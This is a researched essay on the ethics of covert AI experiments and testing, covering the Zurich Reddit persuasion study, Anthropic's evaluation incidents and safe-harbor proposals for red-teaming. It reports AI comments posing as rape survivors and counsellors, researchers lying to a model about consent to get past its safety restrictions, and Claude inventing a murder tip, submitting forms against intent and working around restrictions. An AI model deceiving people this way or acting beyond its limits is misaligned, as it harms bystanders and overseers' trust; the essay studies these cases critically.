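Members of the forum, r/changemyview, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. An author who changes their view, even in part, awards the persuasive comment a "delta". The forum had 3.8 million users and banned undisclosed AI content. The researchers started with 34 accounts, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025), but within two weeks Reddit had hidden the posts of 21 from other users, and the experiment continued with the other 13.

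The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes the researchers' method. They first filtered out posts that needed knowledge of events after 2023, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, another model also read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. In the third condition, the researchers used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the models wrote 16 replies, an AI judge chose one through a knockout tournament, and an account posted it, typically after a delay of about 15 minutes.

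Many of the replies used invented identities. In *META: Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), the forum's moderators listed some of these false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. One account posed as a worker at a domestic violence shelter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

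Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to label 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators had released with Reddit's permission. They found first-person claims to an identity in 43% of the comments and references to the other person's identity in 46%. The 46% figure probably overstates how often the accounts targeted anyone personally, because it includes remarks about groups such as teenagers or American tourists. The 43% figure is more damaging because an AI model has no job, ethnicity or past. If the labels are right, more than 650 comments contained a lie about who was speaking.

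### How persuasive the comments were

The draft covers 1,061 posts, of which the researchers analysed 478. It gives these rates:

| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, trained on past deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human members | 3% | 2–3% |

The AI comments probably did earn deltas more often than human ones, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. The researchers excluded posts that were later deleted, which were more than half of the total. People who awarded a delta may have been less likely to delete their posts, so the exclusion could have inflated the AI's rate. If the three groups were about equal in size, the rates imply roughly 70 deltas, which is 15% of the 478 remaining posts but less than 7% of all 1,061. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate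 Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives final totals of 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8%. The draft does not state whether the human rate also excludes deleted posts, so the AI advantage could be about fivefold or closer to twofold.

A delta is also a limited measure, because it records only that someone publicly acknowledged a good point. Nobody checked whether the new opinion lasted. Alpert and Adams (2025) also point out, in *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person or a program’*, that some of the posters may not have been people.

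Personalising the replies was the most intrusive part of the experiment, but the difference between the personalised and generic replies is far too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers could not have known this beforehand.

### What the ethics committee reviewed

In April 2024 the researchers submitted a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate. Only one of its four studies used chatbots in online forums. The faculty's ethics committee called that study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025).

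The researchers later wrote that the committee had approved the study. The university said the committee's advice was not legally binding. Both statements may be accurate, but a committee that can only advise offers participants little protection. The researchers also told neither the forum's members nor its moderators about the study while it was running.

According to the moderators, the committee had authorised "values based arguments", but the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. This was a large change because they now had to profile the people they were arguing with. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the lead researcher had left the university by then. The university says the experiment started only after that departure in September 2024 and that the researchers are responsible for it. Forum members'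 protection therefore depended on a committee whose university disclaimed the study, although the researchers kept citing the committee's approval number.

The researchers also falsely told the profiling model that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", so it need not worry about ethics or privacy, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. No user had done either. Alpert and Adams believe the researchers wrote this to get around the models' safety restrictions, which is the obvious explanation.

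This lie was worse than an invented electricity bill, because a refusal by the model might have protected the people being profiled. The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations* reports that Matt Hodgkinson of the Directory of Open Access Journals found it ironic that the researchers had to lie to the model. The lie also suggests that the researchers knew such profiling would normally need consent to be acceptable.

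### The researchers' defence

The researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. People who want to manipulate opinion with AI will not announce themselves, so platforms need to know how well such manipulation works. The moderators replied that the study showed nothing new. The philosopher Christian Tarsney told The Atlantic that laboratory experiments had already found AI to be more persuasive than most people (*‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’*, 2025).

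The researchers have the stronger case in this exchange. Laboratory participants are usually paid to read an argument to the end, while people online can ignore it. A result from ordinary use could have been very different from a laboratory result, and later work suggests that it often is.

The researchers also said that one of them had read every comment before posting it, to make sure none was harmful. This check seems to have been weak. According to The Decoder, one account argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. A reviewer also could not know who would read a comment about rape, or what had happened to that reader. The check does not help defend the invented identities either, because it means a person read "I'm a male survivor" and decided to post it.

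The researchers' strongest argument was that experiments based on consent "can't simulate how users behave when unaware of persuasive attempts". The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had recently used posts from the same forum to measure how persuasive its models were. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reports that OpenAI worked from a downloaded copy, and Alpert and Adams write that it recruited testers to rate the replies.

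OpenAI's method deceives no forum members, but it has a narrower use. A paid rater can judge whether an argument about teachers' pay is convincing, but did not hold the opinion that the argument is meant to change. OpenAI's study is therefore good evidence that researchers can compare AI and human arguments without an experiment on the public, but weaker evidence that they can measure how often real people change their minds.

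*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a November 2026 experiment that comes closer. The researchers recruited registered voters in three American states to use a general-purpose chatbot, and the participants consented beforehand to a study in which they might encounter persuasive information. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot began arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fit naturally into a conversation. These participants did not know that basic income was the topic or that the chatbot had been instructed to persuade them.

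Eight weeks of this moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about one percentage point. In another group in the same study, a single open argument with a chatbot moved it by 21 points. So the Zurich team was right that artificial settings can mislead, but Velez and colleagues showed this with people who had agreed to take part. They acknowledge that the warning may have made participants more guarded, but it cannot have made them very hard to persuade, given how far the open argument moved them.

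The experiment does not fully settle the Zurich question, because nobody in it mistook the chatbot for a human. Other researchers have also used consent to address that problem. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants agreed to converse without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

Getting consent does cost more. Velez and colleagues had to build a platform and invite almost five million voters. Over the eight weeks, they paid each participant $4 for every week with at least ten conversations and $2 for every weekly survey, plus $10 for the final survey. The Zurich team used an existing forum moderated by volunteers. The *Belmont Report* distinguishes research that disclosure would destroy from research where it would only inconvenience the investigator, and most of the Zurich experiment probably belongs in the second category.

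### Whether a board could have waived consent

American rules presumably did not bind a Swiss team, but the five conditions for a consent waiver are a good way to examine the dispute.

The first is minimal risk. The university judged the risks minimal, and for most posts it was probably right. Anyone who argues with strangers online about pit bulls or house prices already meets people who are mistaken or lying. The judgement is much harder to accept for a discussion of sexual violence against men, where a real survivor might have confided in an account that claimed to be a survivor too. The researchers were already filtering posts and could easily have excluded such discussions, but their draft describes only one filter, which concerns recent events.

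The research must also be impracticable without the waiver. Labeling every AI-written comment would have ruined the experiment, but the researchers could have asked the moderators to announce that some replies over the coming months might come from AI, and to let members opt out. The moderators wrote that they would have declined an undisclosed experiment, but that refusal would not have made asking impracticable. One moderator told Retraction Watch that they were "very happy to provide data and aid" to researchers who approach them first.

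The condition on identifiable private information is less clear. The users' old comments were public and mostly under pseudonyms, so a board might not have counted them as private. However, a guess at someone's ethnicity and politics based on 100 comments can reveal more than the person meant to tell anyone. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that the profiling might have broken the law. If a board had counted the profiles as private, the researchers would have had to show that they could not do the study without them. They needed profiles to study personalisation, but volunteers could have given the same five details on a form.

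The experiment most clearly fails the condition that a waiver must not adversely affect subjects' rights and welfare. Members of r/changemyview had a rule against undisclosed AI, and some had joined because of it, whereas employers who receive false job applications have no promise that every applicant is real. Logan MacGregor, a moderator who had left most other social media, called the forum "a safe human place" and told The Washington Post that the experiment left him feeling violated. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a Swiss cantonal ethics commission, told Swissinfo that the problem went beyond deception, because the researchers wilfully broke rules that a community had built its trust on.

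The experiment also handled the fifth condition badly, which is to tell subjects afterwards where appropriate. A board could still reasonably have approved a more modest experiment that had the moderators' agreement, used generic arguments, and avoided invented life stories and discussions of trauma. That version would probably have produced much the same main result.

### A notice that came months late

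The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after they had finished collecting data. They called the message a disclosure step in an approved study. They explained that they had posted undisclosed AI-written comments, apologised for breaking the rules, and attached a list of accounts and a link to the draft. According to The Atlantic, they also asked to "debrief" the forum by announcing the experiment to its members, and the moderators' anger surprised them.

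The moderators complained to the university and waited for its answer before telling anyone else. Members learned about the experiment on 26 April, 40 days after the moderators did and about five months after the first comments. The moderators had a reason to wait, but they share responsibility for those 40 days.

A public announcement is a poor way to debrief individuals, because it misses everyone who has stopped visiting the forum. The researchers had the username of every user they had replied to and could have written to each one. A proper message would have identified the AI's comment, listed what was false in it and shown the user the traits the researchers had guessed. It would also have let the user withdraw from the study, which would have removed one conversation out of hundreds. Nobody has reported that the researchers sent such messages.

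The moderators had left the comments up so that members could read them in context. Reddit then removed the accounts and their comments, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The removal protected new readers from the false stories but made it harder for people to work out what had happened to them. A poster who remembered changing her mind in January would have had to search the archive that the moderators later released.

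Even a prompt and complete message afterwards could not have given these people the choice they should have had, which was whether to debate with a machine at all. They could ask the researchers to delete their data, but they could not take back the time they spent arguing or anything personal they told an AI posing as a survivor. Diana Baumrind made this objection to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, and it is stronger here because Milgram's volunteers at least knew that they were in an experiment.

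### Whether debriefing undoes false beliefs and distress

Psychologists have known for decades that telling people the truth after deceiving them may not undo the effects of the deception. In "Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception" (1975), Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them scores that had nothing to do with their answers. After learning that the scores were meaningless, students who had received high ones still rated their ability higher than the other students rated theirs. The effect largely disappeared when the debriefing also explained that people tend to hold on to beliefs after losing the evidence for them.

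Newer evidence is more encouraging. In "Debriefing works" (2023), Ciara Greene and Gillian Murphy report that people who read invented news stories about COVID-19 showed a decline in false beliefs and false memories of the stories a week after a detailed debriefing. Persuasion by AI also seems to be reversible. In "Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies" (2026), a model persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories, and a corrective conversation then undid those beliefs. Everyone who had heard the false claims completed a debriefing before leaving.

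The Zurich notice had few of the features that seem to make debriefing work. In the studies where debriefing seemed to work, participants had consented, and the correction was prompt and specific. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), the researchers told participants at the end whether a human or an AI had tried to persuade them and gave them the correct quiz answers.

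Most debates on r/changemyview have no agreed correct answer. The argument that paying physics teachers more would cause resentment is no worse for having come from an AI. But if the AI persuaded a user with the testimony of a surrogate mother who never existed, the user changed their mind because of false evidence, and they would learn this only from a message about that particular comment.

The evidence on distress is thinner. "Amelioration of Deception and Harm in Psychological Research" (1983), by Stephen Smith and Deborah Richardson, reports a survey of 464 students who had taken part in psychology experiments. The deceived students rated the experience more favourably than the rest, apparently because they received better debriefings. However, these students had chosen to take part, and an experiment may deprive people of that choice even if they feel content afterwards.

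In the Zurich case, the announcement probably caused most of the distress, since few posters had reason to be upset before it. Casey Fiesler, who studies online communities, took the forum's angry response as evidence that the experiment had done harm. The researchers could not have avoided harm by keeping quiet, because members would have gone on believing the invented stories. Baumrind blamed this kind of dilemma on an experiment's design.

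### What happened afterwards

The university issued the principal investigator a formal warning. It promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments. But it told the moderators that blocking publication would be out of proportion to the value of the findings. The researchers first resisted calls to withhold their results, but later apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data.

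The experimenters' main defence was that the importance of what the public would learn justified the deception. That defence became much weaker when the public got only an unfinished draft. Outside researchers, including Jaidka and Ahmed, have recovered some of the value by studying the released comments, but their archive doesn't identify the model or condition behind each comment. If the experimenters had asked the moderators in 2024, they might have been refused, but they would then have had time to design a study they could publish.

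The researchers had reason to want the protection that anonymity gave them. One told a colleague that they were receiving dozens of death threats, according to The Atlantic. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced "formal legal demands" against the team and the university. Neither Reddit nor the university seems to have reported the outcome of those demands or of the university's own investigation.

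Other researchers worried that the scandal would hurt their own work. Members of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research wrote in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) that companies had used earlier scandals to justify restricting outside research while continuing to experiment on their own users. They asked ethics boards to be more vigilant and called for laws that make companies disclose their experiments too. The call for disclosure laws is fair, because a covert test denies forum members the choice of whether to take part, whether a professor or a platform runs it.

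Reddit told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward and had since improved its detection tools. On 25 March 2026 it announced labels for permitted automated accounts and checks to confirm that some suspicious accounts belong to humans, according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). The policy responds to the general growth of bots, and the coverage does not link it to the Zurich experiment. Chief executive Steve Huffman wrote that Reddit wants to know whether a person runs an account without learning who that person is, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026). Such a check might not have stopped the Zurich team, because a person ran every account and read each AI comment before posting it.

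## Tests that reach bystanders: a false police tip and two earlier studies

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that, during an automated test, one of its models had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real unsolved murder. No detective read it. Two university studies that caused an outcry in 2021 burdened other people more. One team sent deliberately flawed code to the programmers who maintain Linux, and another sent website owners questions that some of them took for legal threats. University ethics boards decided that neither study was human-subjects research. In all three cases the testers focused more on the system they were studying than on the people who might read the messages.

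### What the model sent to the police

Anthropic had told the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. On the night of 18 July it reached a page about a killing on the police department's website for unsolved murders. The model wrote in the tip form that it might have information and recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the page did not describe a suspect. The model asked the police to get in touch, left the name and contact fields empty, and submitted the form.

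The model's instructions told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or "submit anything destructive". Anthropic acknowledged that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Whoever wrote them was probably thinking of deleted data and unwanted orders. A false witness statement is arguably destructive too, but the instructions left that judgement to the model, on a page that nobody at Anthropic had chosen or read.

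This case differed from the other covert tests because Anthropic was testing its own model, not the police website, and nobody planned for the model to pose as a witness. The difference mattered little to the police, who received a false statement from a test they knew nothing about.

Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, which is plausible. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company attributes most of the incidents it disclosed that day to "persistence", meaning Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. Persistence does not seem to explain the tip, because nothing stood in the model's way. The design of the test is a better explanation, since a model that has to invent a task for a page with a form will often fill in the form.

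Other tests had the same problem. Anthropic's models submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, one in May and 19 in August, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The department processed none of them. In a related test, Claude was supposed to fill in forms and stop before the last step, but several times it submitted them because it expected another confirmation page.

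People also submit forms by mistake, but they rarely fill in the same form a thousand times. Anthropic has Claude repeat each evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times, according to a passage from its report quoted in Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026). If an unwanted submission happens on average once in 1,000 runs, the chance of at least one over that many runs is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A tester who automates a conversation should therefore plan for accidents that would be too rare to worry about in a single chat.

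### Eighty-one days

The tip went to a spam folder, and police officials have not explained why. Anthropic found the tip while reviewing old test transcripts on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say Anthropic told them on 7 October, nine days later. A note in Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October, when the two sides met.

The department called the delay "unacceptable" and pointed out that unsolved cases involve grieving families. Anthropic replied that it had shared the finding as soon as its technical review was complete. Anthropic judged in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact".

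The first 72 days are easier to understand than the last nine, because Anthropic first reviewed its cybersecurity tests, which seemed more dangerous, and reached the random webpages later. By 28 September it knew enough to shut down the test that had produced the tip, and according to the police it did so that day. The department needed only the tip's date, its wording and the fact that it was false to discard it. Anthropic could have sent those details in a short email that afternoon and finished its technical review afterwards.

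Anthropic is right that little came of the tip, but its precautions were not the reason. A detective who read the tip would have had no way to question the supposed witness, because the contact fields were blank. Landymore (2026) reports in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* that the department treats tips as leads, not facts. A wrongful arrest was therefore very unlikely. The tip was more likely to waste a day of enquiries, or to leave a false sighting in a murder file that somebody would take seriously years later.

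Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is satisfied that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also built a tool to detect and block these actions, and when the company tested it on the cases in the report, it stopped all of them. This is a much better safeguard than a longer list of forbidden actions, because it does not depend on the model's judgement about what counts as destructive.

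### Flawed patches for Linux

In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, computer scientists at the University of Minnesota, tested whether someone could get harmful code into an open-source project by presenting it as a repair. They used invented names to email three small, deliberately flawed patches to maintainers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. Maintainers review proposed changes and decide which to accept. Wu and Lu said that whenever a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they immediately pointed out the flaw and asked the maintainer not to use the patch.

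Wu and Lu did not consult the university's ethics board beforehand because they did not think they were studying people. When other researchers complained later that year, the board reviewed the study and agreed that it was not research on people. Wu and Lu apologised for wasting the maintainers' time but kept their paper, "On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software via Hypocrite Commits" (2021), which a leading security conference had accepted.

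The dispute became much worse in April 2021, when a doctoral student in the same group sent Linux poor-quality patches that the student said came from a new bug-finding tool. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, suspected another experiment and stopped accepting contributions from the entire university. "Our community does not appreciate being experimented on," he wrote. The university suspended the research, and the team apologized in an open letter and withdrew the paper.

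In the letter, the researchers said they had not asked permission because the maintainers would then have watched for the patches. That is a good reason not to warn the reviewers, but the researchers could still have told someone else. David Rosenhan told an administrator and the chief psychologist at his first hospital what he was doing, and companies that hire people to attack their computer systems often tell only one or two managers. A senior figure at Linux could have agreed to a trial at an unannounced time, kept it away from overworked maintainers and made sure that no flawed patch reached users.

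The three patches were each under five lines long and probably took little time to review, but the aftermath took far longer. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board reported in May 2021 that developers had rechecked 435 past contributions from the university. They found that 349 were correct and 39 needed repair, while most of the rest no longer mattered or had already been fixed. If each check took 15 minutes, which is a guess, the work took about 109 hours, most of it spent confirming that good-faith contributions were correct. Within months, the kind of distrust Kai Erikson feared had spread to a whole university.

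The advisory board also concluded that maintainers had caught or ignored every invalid patch in the experiment. This seems to conflict with Wu and Lu's account that they stepped in after maintainers approved the patches. If the board is right, the experiment was weaker evidence of a danger than Wu and Lu suggested, and the public benefit that might have justified the deception was smaller.

### Privacy questions that looked like legal threats

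In the second study, Ross Teixeira and Jonathan Mayer at Princeton and Gunes Acar at Radboud University studied how websites respond to people who ask for a copy of their personal data. European law gives people the right to this copy, and California law gives it to the state's residents. In 2021 the team emailed websites under invented names, asking how they handled such requests and what information a person would have to supply.

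The emails said that the sender was not making a request yet, but they ended by asking for a reply within a fixed time, 45 days in the Californian version, "as required by" a numbered section of the law. An owner who knew the law might have noticed that the deadline applied to formal requests and not to general questions, but many would not have known this. The Californian law covers only businesses above certain thresholds, such as $25 million in annual revenue, yet some of the emails went to people who ran blogs or small community sites in their spare time.

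Some recipients thought a lawsuit was coming, and some reported consulting lawyers. Others took the emails for a scam. One man who ran a small social-media server complained that the researchers had made him a human subject without his consent. Princeton's ethics board had reviewed the study in advance and decided it was not research on human subjects.

Mayer, the senior researcher, apologised in December 2021 and wrote that "the responsibility is mine". The team stopped sending emails, told recipients to disregard the earlier ones and promised to delete all the replies by the end of the year. Mayer also promised to write up the episode as a case study for teaching research ethics. This was a better response than Minnesota's because the team tried to reach everyone it had misled, although it could not refund anyone's legal bills.

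The researchers had a reasonable argument for using invented names, since a company might answer a Princeton professor more carefully than an ordinary customer. That argument does not justify the legal deadline, because an invented customer can ask how to get a copy of her data without citing a statute. The deadline may have brought in more replies, but if so, it did so by pressuring people who owed the sender nothing. The team could also have removed small sites from its list, or sent twenty emails first and waited a week to see how people reacted.

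### Why the boards found no human subjects

The American definition of a human subject depends on whom the information is about. A website owner who explains how the site handles data requests gives information about the site, so Princeton's board may have applied the definition correctly. Minnesota's decision is harder to defend, because Wu and Lu wanted to see whether reviewers would notice a flaw, which is close to measuring how well particular people do their jobs. Wu and Lu said they were studying the review process and collected no personal information.

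Even a correct decision left the recipients unprotected. A frightened blogger who pays a lawyer for advice and never replies supplies no data, but he still loses money because of the study.

The definition doesn't cover who will open the message or what that person will think it means, but both boards could have asked. Asking takes a few minutes and would probably have exposed the problem with the legal deadline. The question matters even more in tests of chatbots, because a tester who believes she is writing to software has little reason to ask it.

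### How a chatbot conversation reaches a person

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes what the company does when it detects a ChatGPT user who plans to harm someone else. It sends the conversation to a small team of reviewers, who may close the account. If they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI may tell the police. The company said at the time that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

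OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adult users name a friend or relative. When the system detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT first warns the user that OpenAI may notify this person. Trained reviewers then decide whether to send an alert, usually aiming to finish their review within an hour. The alert gives only the general reason and includes no part of the conversation.

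That last detail protects the user's privacy, but it also prevents the friend from seeing that a story is invented. Suppose a researcher follows the usual advice and tests ChatGPT from her own account, under her real name. If she once named her sister as her trusted contact and has forgotten, her script about suicide could trigger an alert to her sister that looks real. An account under a false name would have avoided this. Honesty towards the company and care for bystanders usually favour the same choice, but here they conflict unless she removes the contact or warns her sister first.

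After the warning, a careful tester can stop and write at once that she is safe and that the story was part of a test. OpenAI does not promise that this will cancel the review.

Invented crises also take reviewers' time away from real ones. Suppose a tester runs 30 alarming scripts in one hour, all 30 go to human review, and each review takes ten minutes. That adds five hours of work for a team that aims to respond within an hour. Running two scripts a day would take about two weeks and produce the same data with almost no effect on the queue.

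On a company's customer-service site, it may be harder to notice when a person joins the chat. Some sites announce a handover and give the agent's name, but others keep the same window and polite tone, and agents often send prepared replies that read like a machine's. The EU's AI Act requires companies to make clear to people that they are talking to an AI system, but not to announce when a human takes over. A long pause or a typing error is only weak evidence that one has.

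If the energy supplier passes 2% of its chats to staff without telling customers, the researcher's forty conversations have a 55% chance of reaching at least one person. At 5%, the chance is 87%. She could ask, "Am I talking to a person?" Real customers often ask this, so it is unlikely to give the test away, and a human agent has little reason to lie. A chatbot's answer is less dependable, as Pennsylvania's investigator found when a chatbot claimed to be a doctor, but if she mistakes software for a person, she loses only one conversation.

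### Whether testers have caused false alarms

Nobody seems to have documented a chatbot test that made police or relatives rush to help a person who did not exist. The Philadelphia tip was a false report, but a model sent it on its own, and it alarmed no one until Anthropic explained it.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a reviewer who reads an invented crisis may never learn that it was invented, and OpenAI does not publish how many of its reviews turn out to concern tests. Testers also have little reason to look for such cases or to publicise their own. Tests seem to have reached reviewers already on a small scale. Testers posing as parents received seven alerts, and OpenAI has said that those alerts also pass through human review, which would mean that someone at OpenAI judged an imaginary child to be in serious distress at least seven times.

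Seven reviews are a small burden for learning whether the alerts work. The risk would be greater if dozens of groups and competitors each sent thousands of scripts, as Meta's contractors did. Testers should probably treat a false alarm as rare in any one conversation but quite likely across a large automated study.

### Finding the routes and closing them

Before sending anything, a tester should write down every way her messages could reach a person. She can learn most of these routes from help pages or by asking a general question any customer might ask, such as who sees a conversation about suicide. The table lists common routes and ways to close them.

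| Who may be reached | What opens the route | How a tester can close it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A safety reviewer | A script about suicide or violence | Ask an honest general question, or use a milder story |
| A relative or friend | A contact linked to the account | Remove the contact, or link a colleague who knows about the test |
| The police | A threat against someone, or a crisis with an address | Make no threats, and never type a stranger's address |
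| A customer-service agent | A handover, a callback or a booking | Give no phone number, book nothing, and ask who is replying |
| An outside organisation | An AI agent that can send forms or emails | Use a copy of the site, or block sending altogether |

A made-up address may be somebody's home. If the form requires an address, the tester should give her own office address, so that any officer who turns up will find someone who can explain the test.

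The last row is the hardest to manage by listing the routes to bystanders in advance. Anthropic ran its model on random webpages, so nobody could have known beforehand that one would lead to a police department. A tester who cannot list the routes should block the action that would reach bystanders. For example, she could let the agent read live pages and fill in fields, but have the software around it intercept the final click and record what it would have sent. The record would still show her that the model had invented a witness.

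Some tests need one of these routes. The Youth AI Safety Institute had to let a reviewer read the invented conversations to find out whether parents get alerts. But it did not need to involve anyone else, and its testers played the parents themselves.

### Correcting the story and stopping

A tester should write her correction before she begins, while she is calm and has time to choose her words. It should identify the message, state plainly what was false, tell the reader to take no action and name a real person to contact. Being prompt and specific matters for the same reason as in the debriefing studies, and more so if the reader might soon act on the false story.

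Wu and Lu promptly told maintainers that a patch was flawed, which protected the code, but apparently did not tell them at the time that they were part of an experiment. Maintainers had to learn that from the publicity around the paper. Wu and Lu could have sent each of them a short private explanation the same day.

Correcting someone at once can conflict with keeping a test secret. If the energy researcher tells an agent during her third conversation that she is not really a customer, the agent may tell the supplier, and the other 37 conversations may be worthless. The decision should depend on whether the agent is likely to act on the lie. The researcher can wait until the study ends to tell an agent who spent five minutes explaining a payment plan, but she must immediately tell one who believes the customer is about to hurt herself, even if that ruins the study.

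As with leasing assistants, a tester should normally stop when a person takes over, although this leaves gaps in the data. If ten of the forty conversations end at a handover, the researcher should report thirty complete conversations and ten handovers. The researcher should not assume that the ten would have gone like the rest, because the chatbot may well hand over the hardest cases.

Before leaving the chat, the researcher should also tell the agent that nobody is in danger, that the story was a test and how to reach her, and then wait for an answer. Suppose the invented customer has written that she sees no way out, an agent joins the chat, and the researcher follows her rule to stop and leaves without explaining. The agent would think that a suicidal customer had gone silent, and would have a very strong reason to call the police.

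## Testing with permission: proposals for a safe harbor

Some of the harms in these cases would have been smaller if the testers had asked the provider first. A company that knows about a test can keep invented crises away from its safety reviewers and explain a false alarm to the police. But the largest AI companies' terms forbid much of the testing outsiders want to do, and the companies are often vague about when they would allow it. Researchers have therefore proposed a safe harbor, under which a company would agree in advance to tests without knowing who will run them or when.

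### The case for asking first

Suppose a tester finds a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how a teenager can hide an eating disorder. If she publishes the prompt immediately, anyone can use it until the company blocks it. Telling the company first gives it a chance to block the prompt while few people know about it, and she can still publish afterwards.

Permission can also make findings more accurate. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) write in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that a covert tester who gets a refusal often can't tell whether a separate filter caught her message, the model declined or the website cut off the reply. The company could tell her, keep the same model in place until she finished, and correct her mistakes before publication, as OpenAI could have done if it had mentioned earlier that its alerts had a three-hour delay.

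The company's consent can also remove most of the legal risk for testers whose research uses deception, according to Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025) in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*.

These are good reasons to ask permission when the company is likely to agree and can't use the warning to change the result. Often neither condition holds. A company can game an audit it knows about, and Xiao and colleagues warn that it may also steer the research. Longpre and colleagues report that some applicants to companies' research programmes never get an answer, and that researchers widely believe it helps to know someone at OpenAI. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, OpenAI also runs a network of outside testers, but it chooses the members and commissions their work, which for some amounts to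 only five to ten hours a year. Testers who hope to be invited back therefore have a reason to soften their criticism.

### What the terms forbid

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January, require anyone who registers to give "accurate and complete information" and forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, found the same text on 21 October (ConductAtlas, *OpenAI Terms of Use*).

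Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service*, effective 8 October 2025, call for "correct, current, and complete Account information". Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* dates to 12 November 2026, bans jailbreaking "without prior authorization from Anthropic". Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model ignores its restrictions.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, last modified on 17 December 2024, forbids users to get around safety filters, though Google may make exceptions for scientific work or where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harm. This is more generous than a flat ban, but a researcher can't know in advance whether Google will consider her test beneficial enough. Google's general terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, also list "creating fake accounts" as a deceptive use and ban jailbreaking "except as part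 of our safety and bug testing programs".

None of these rules forbids all covert testing. Someone who asks Gemini under her own name what help exists for people in debt hasn't bypassed anything. But an adult who registers as a 13-year-old has given false information, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate's disguised prompts look like attempts to get around safeguards. One clause in Anthropic's consumer terms could apply much more broadly, because it forbids any use of the service that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to "reputational harms". Read literally, that would cover any honest test with an embarrassing result, though the drafters probably didn't intend this.

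### A promise not to sue and a promise not to ban

Shayne Longpre and 22 co-authors published their proposal in March 2024. They knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but gave few details to protect the researchers. In the one case they described, an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator had what the artist called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning, and the artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. Much of the other evidence comes from informal conversations among people who test AI systems. It shows that bans happen but not how often, and it leaves out people whom the terms of service deterred from testing at all.

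The proposal has two parts. The first, a legal safe harbor, is a company's promise not to sue over good-faith research, provided the researcher follows a published disclosure policy. The policy sets out how to report a flaw, how long to wait before publishing and how to protect other people's privacy. The promise would cover research on every kind of output that the company's terms prohibit, whereas most existing promises covered only traditional security flaws, such as those that let someone break into accounts.

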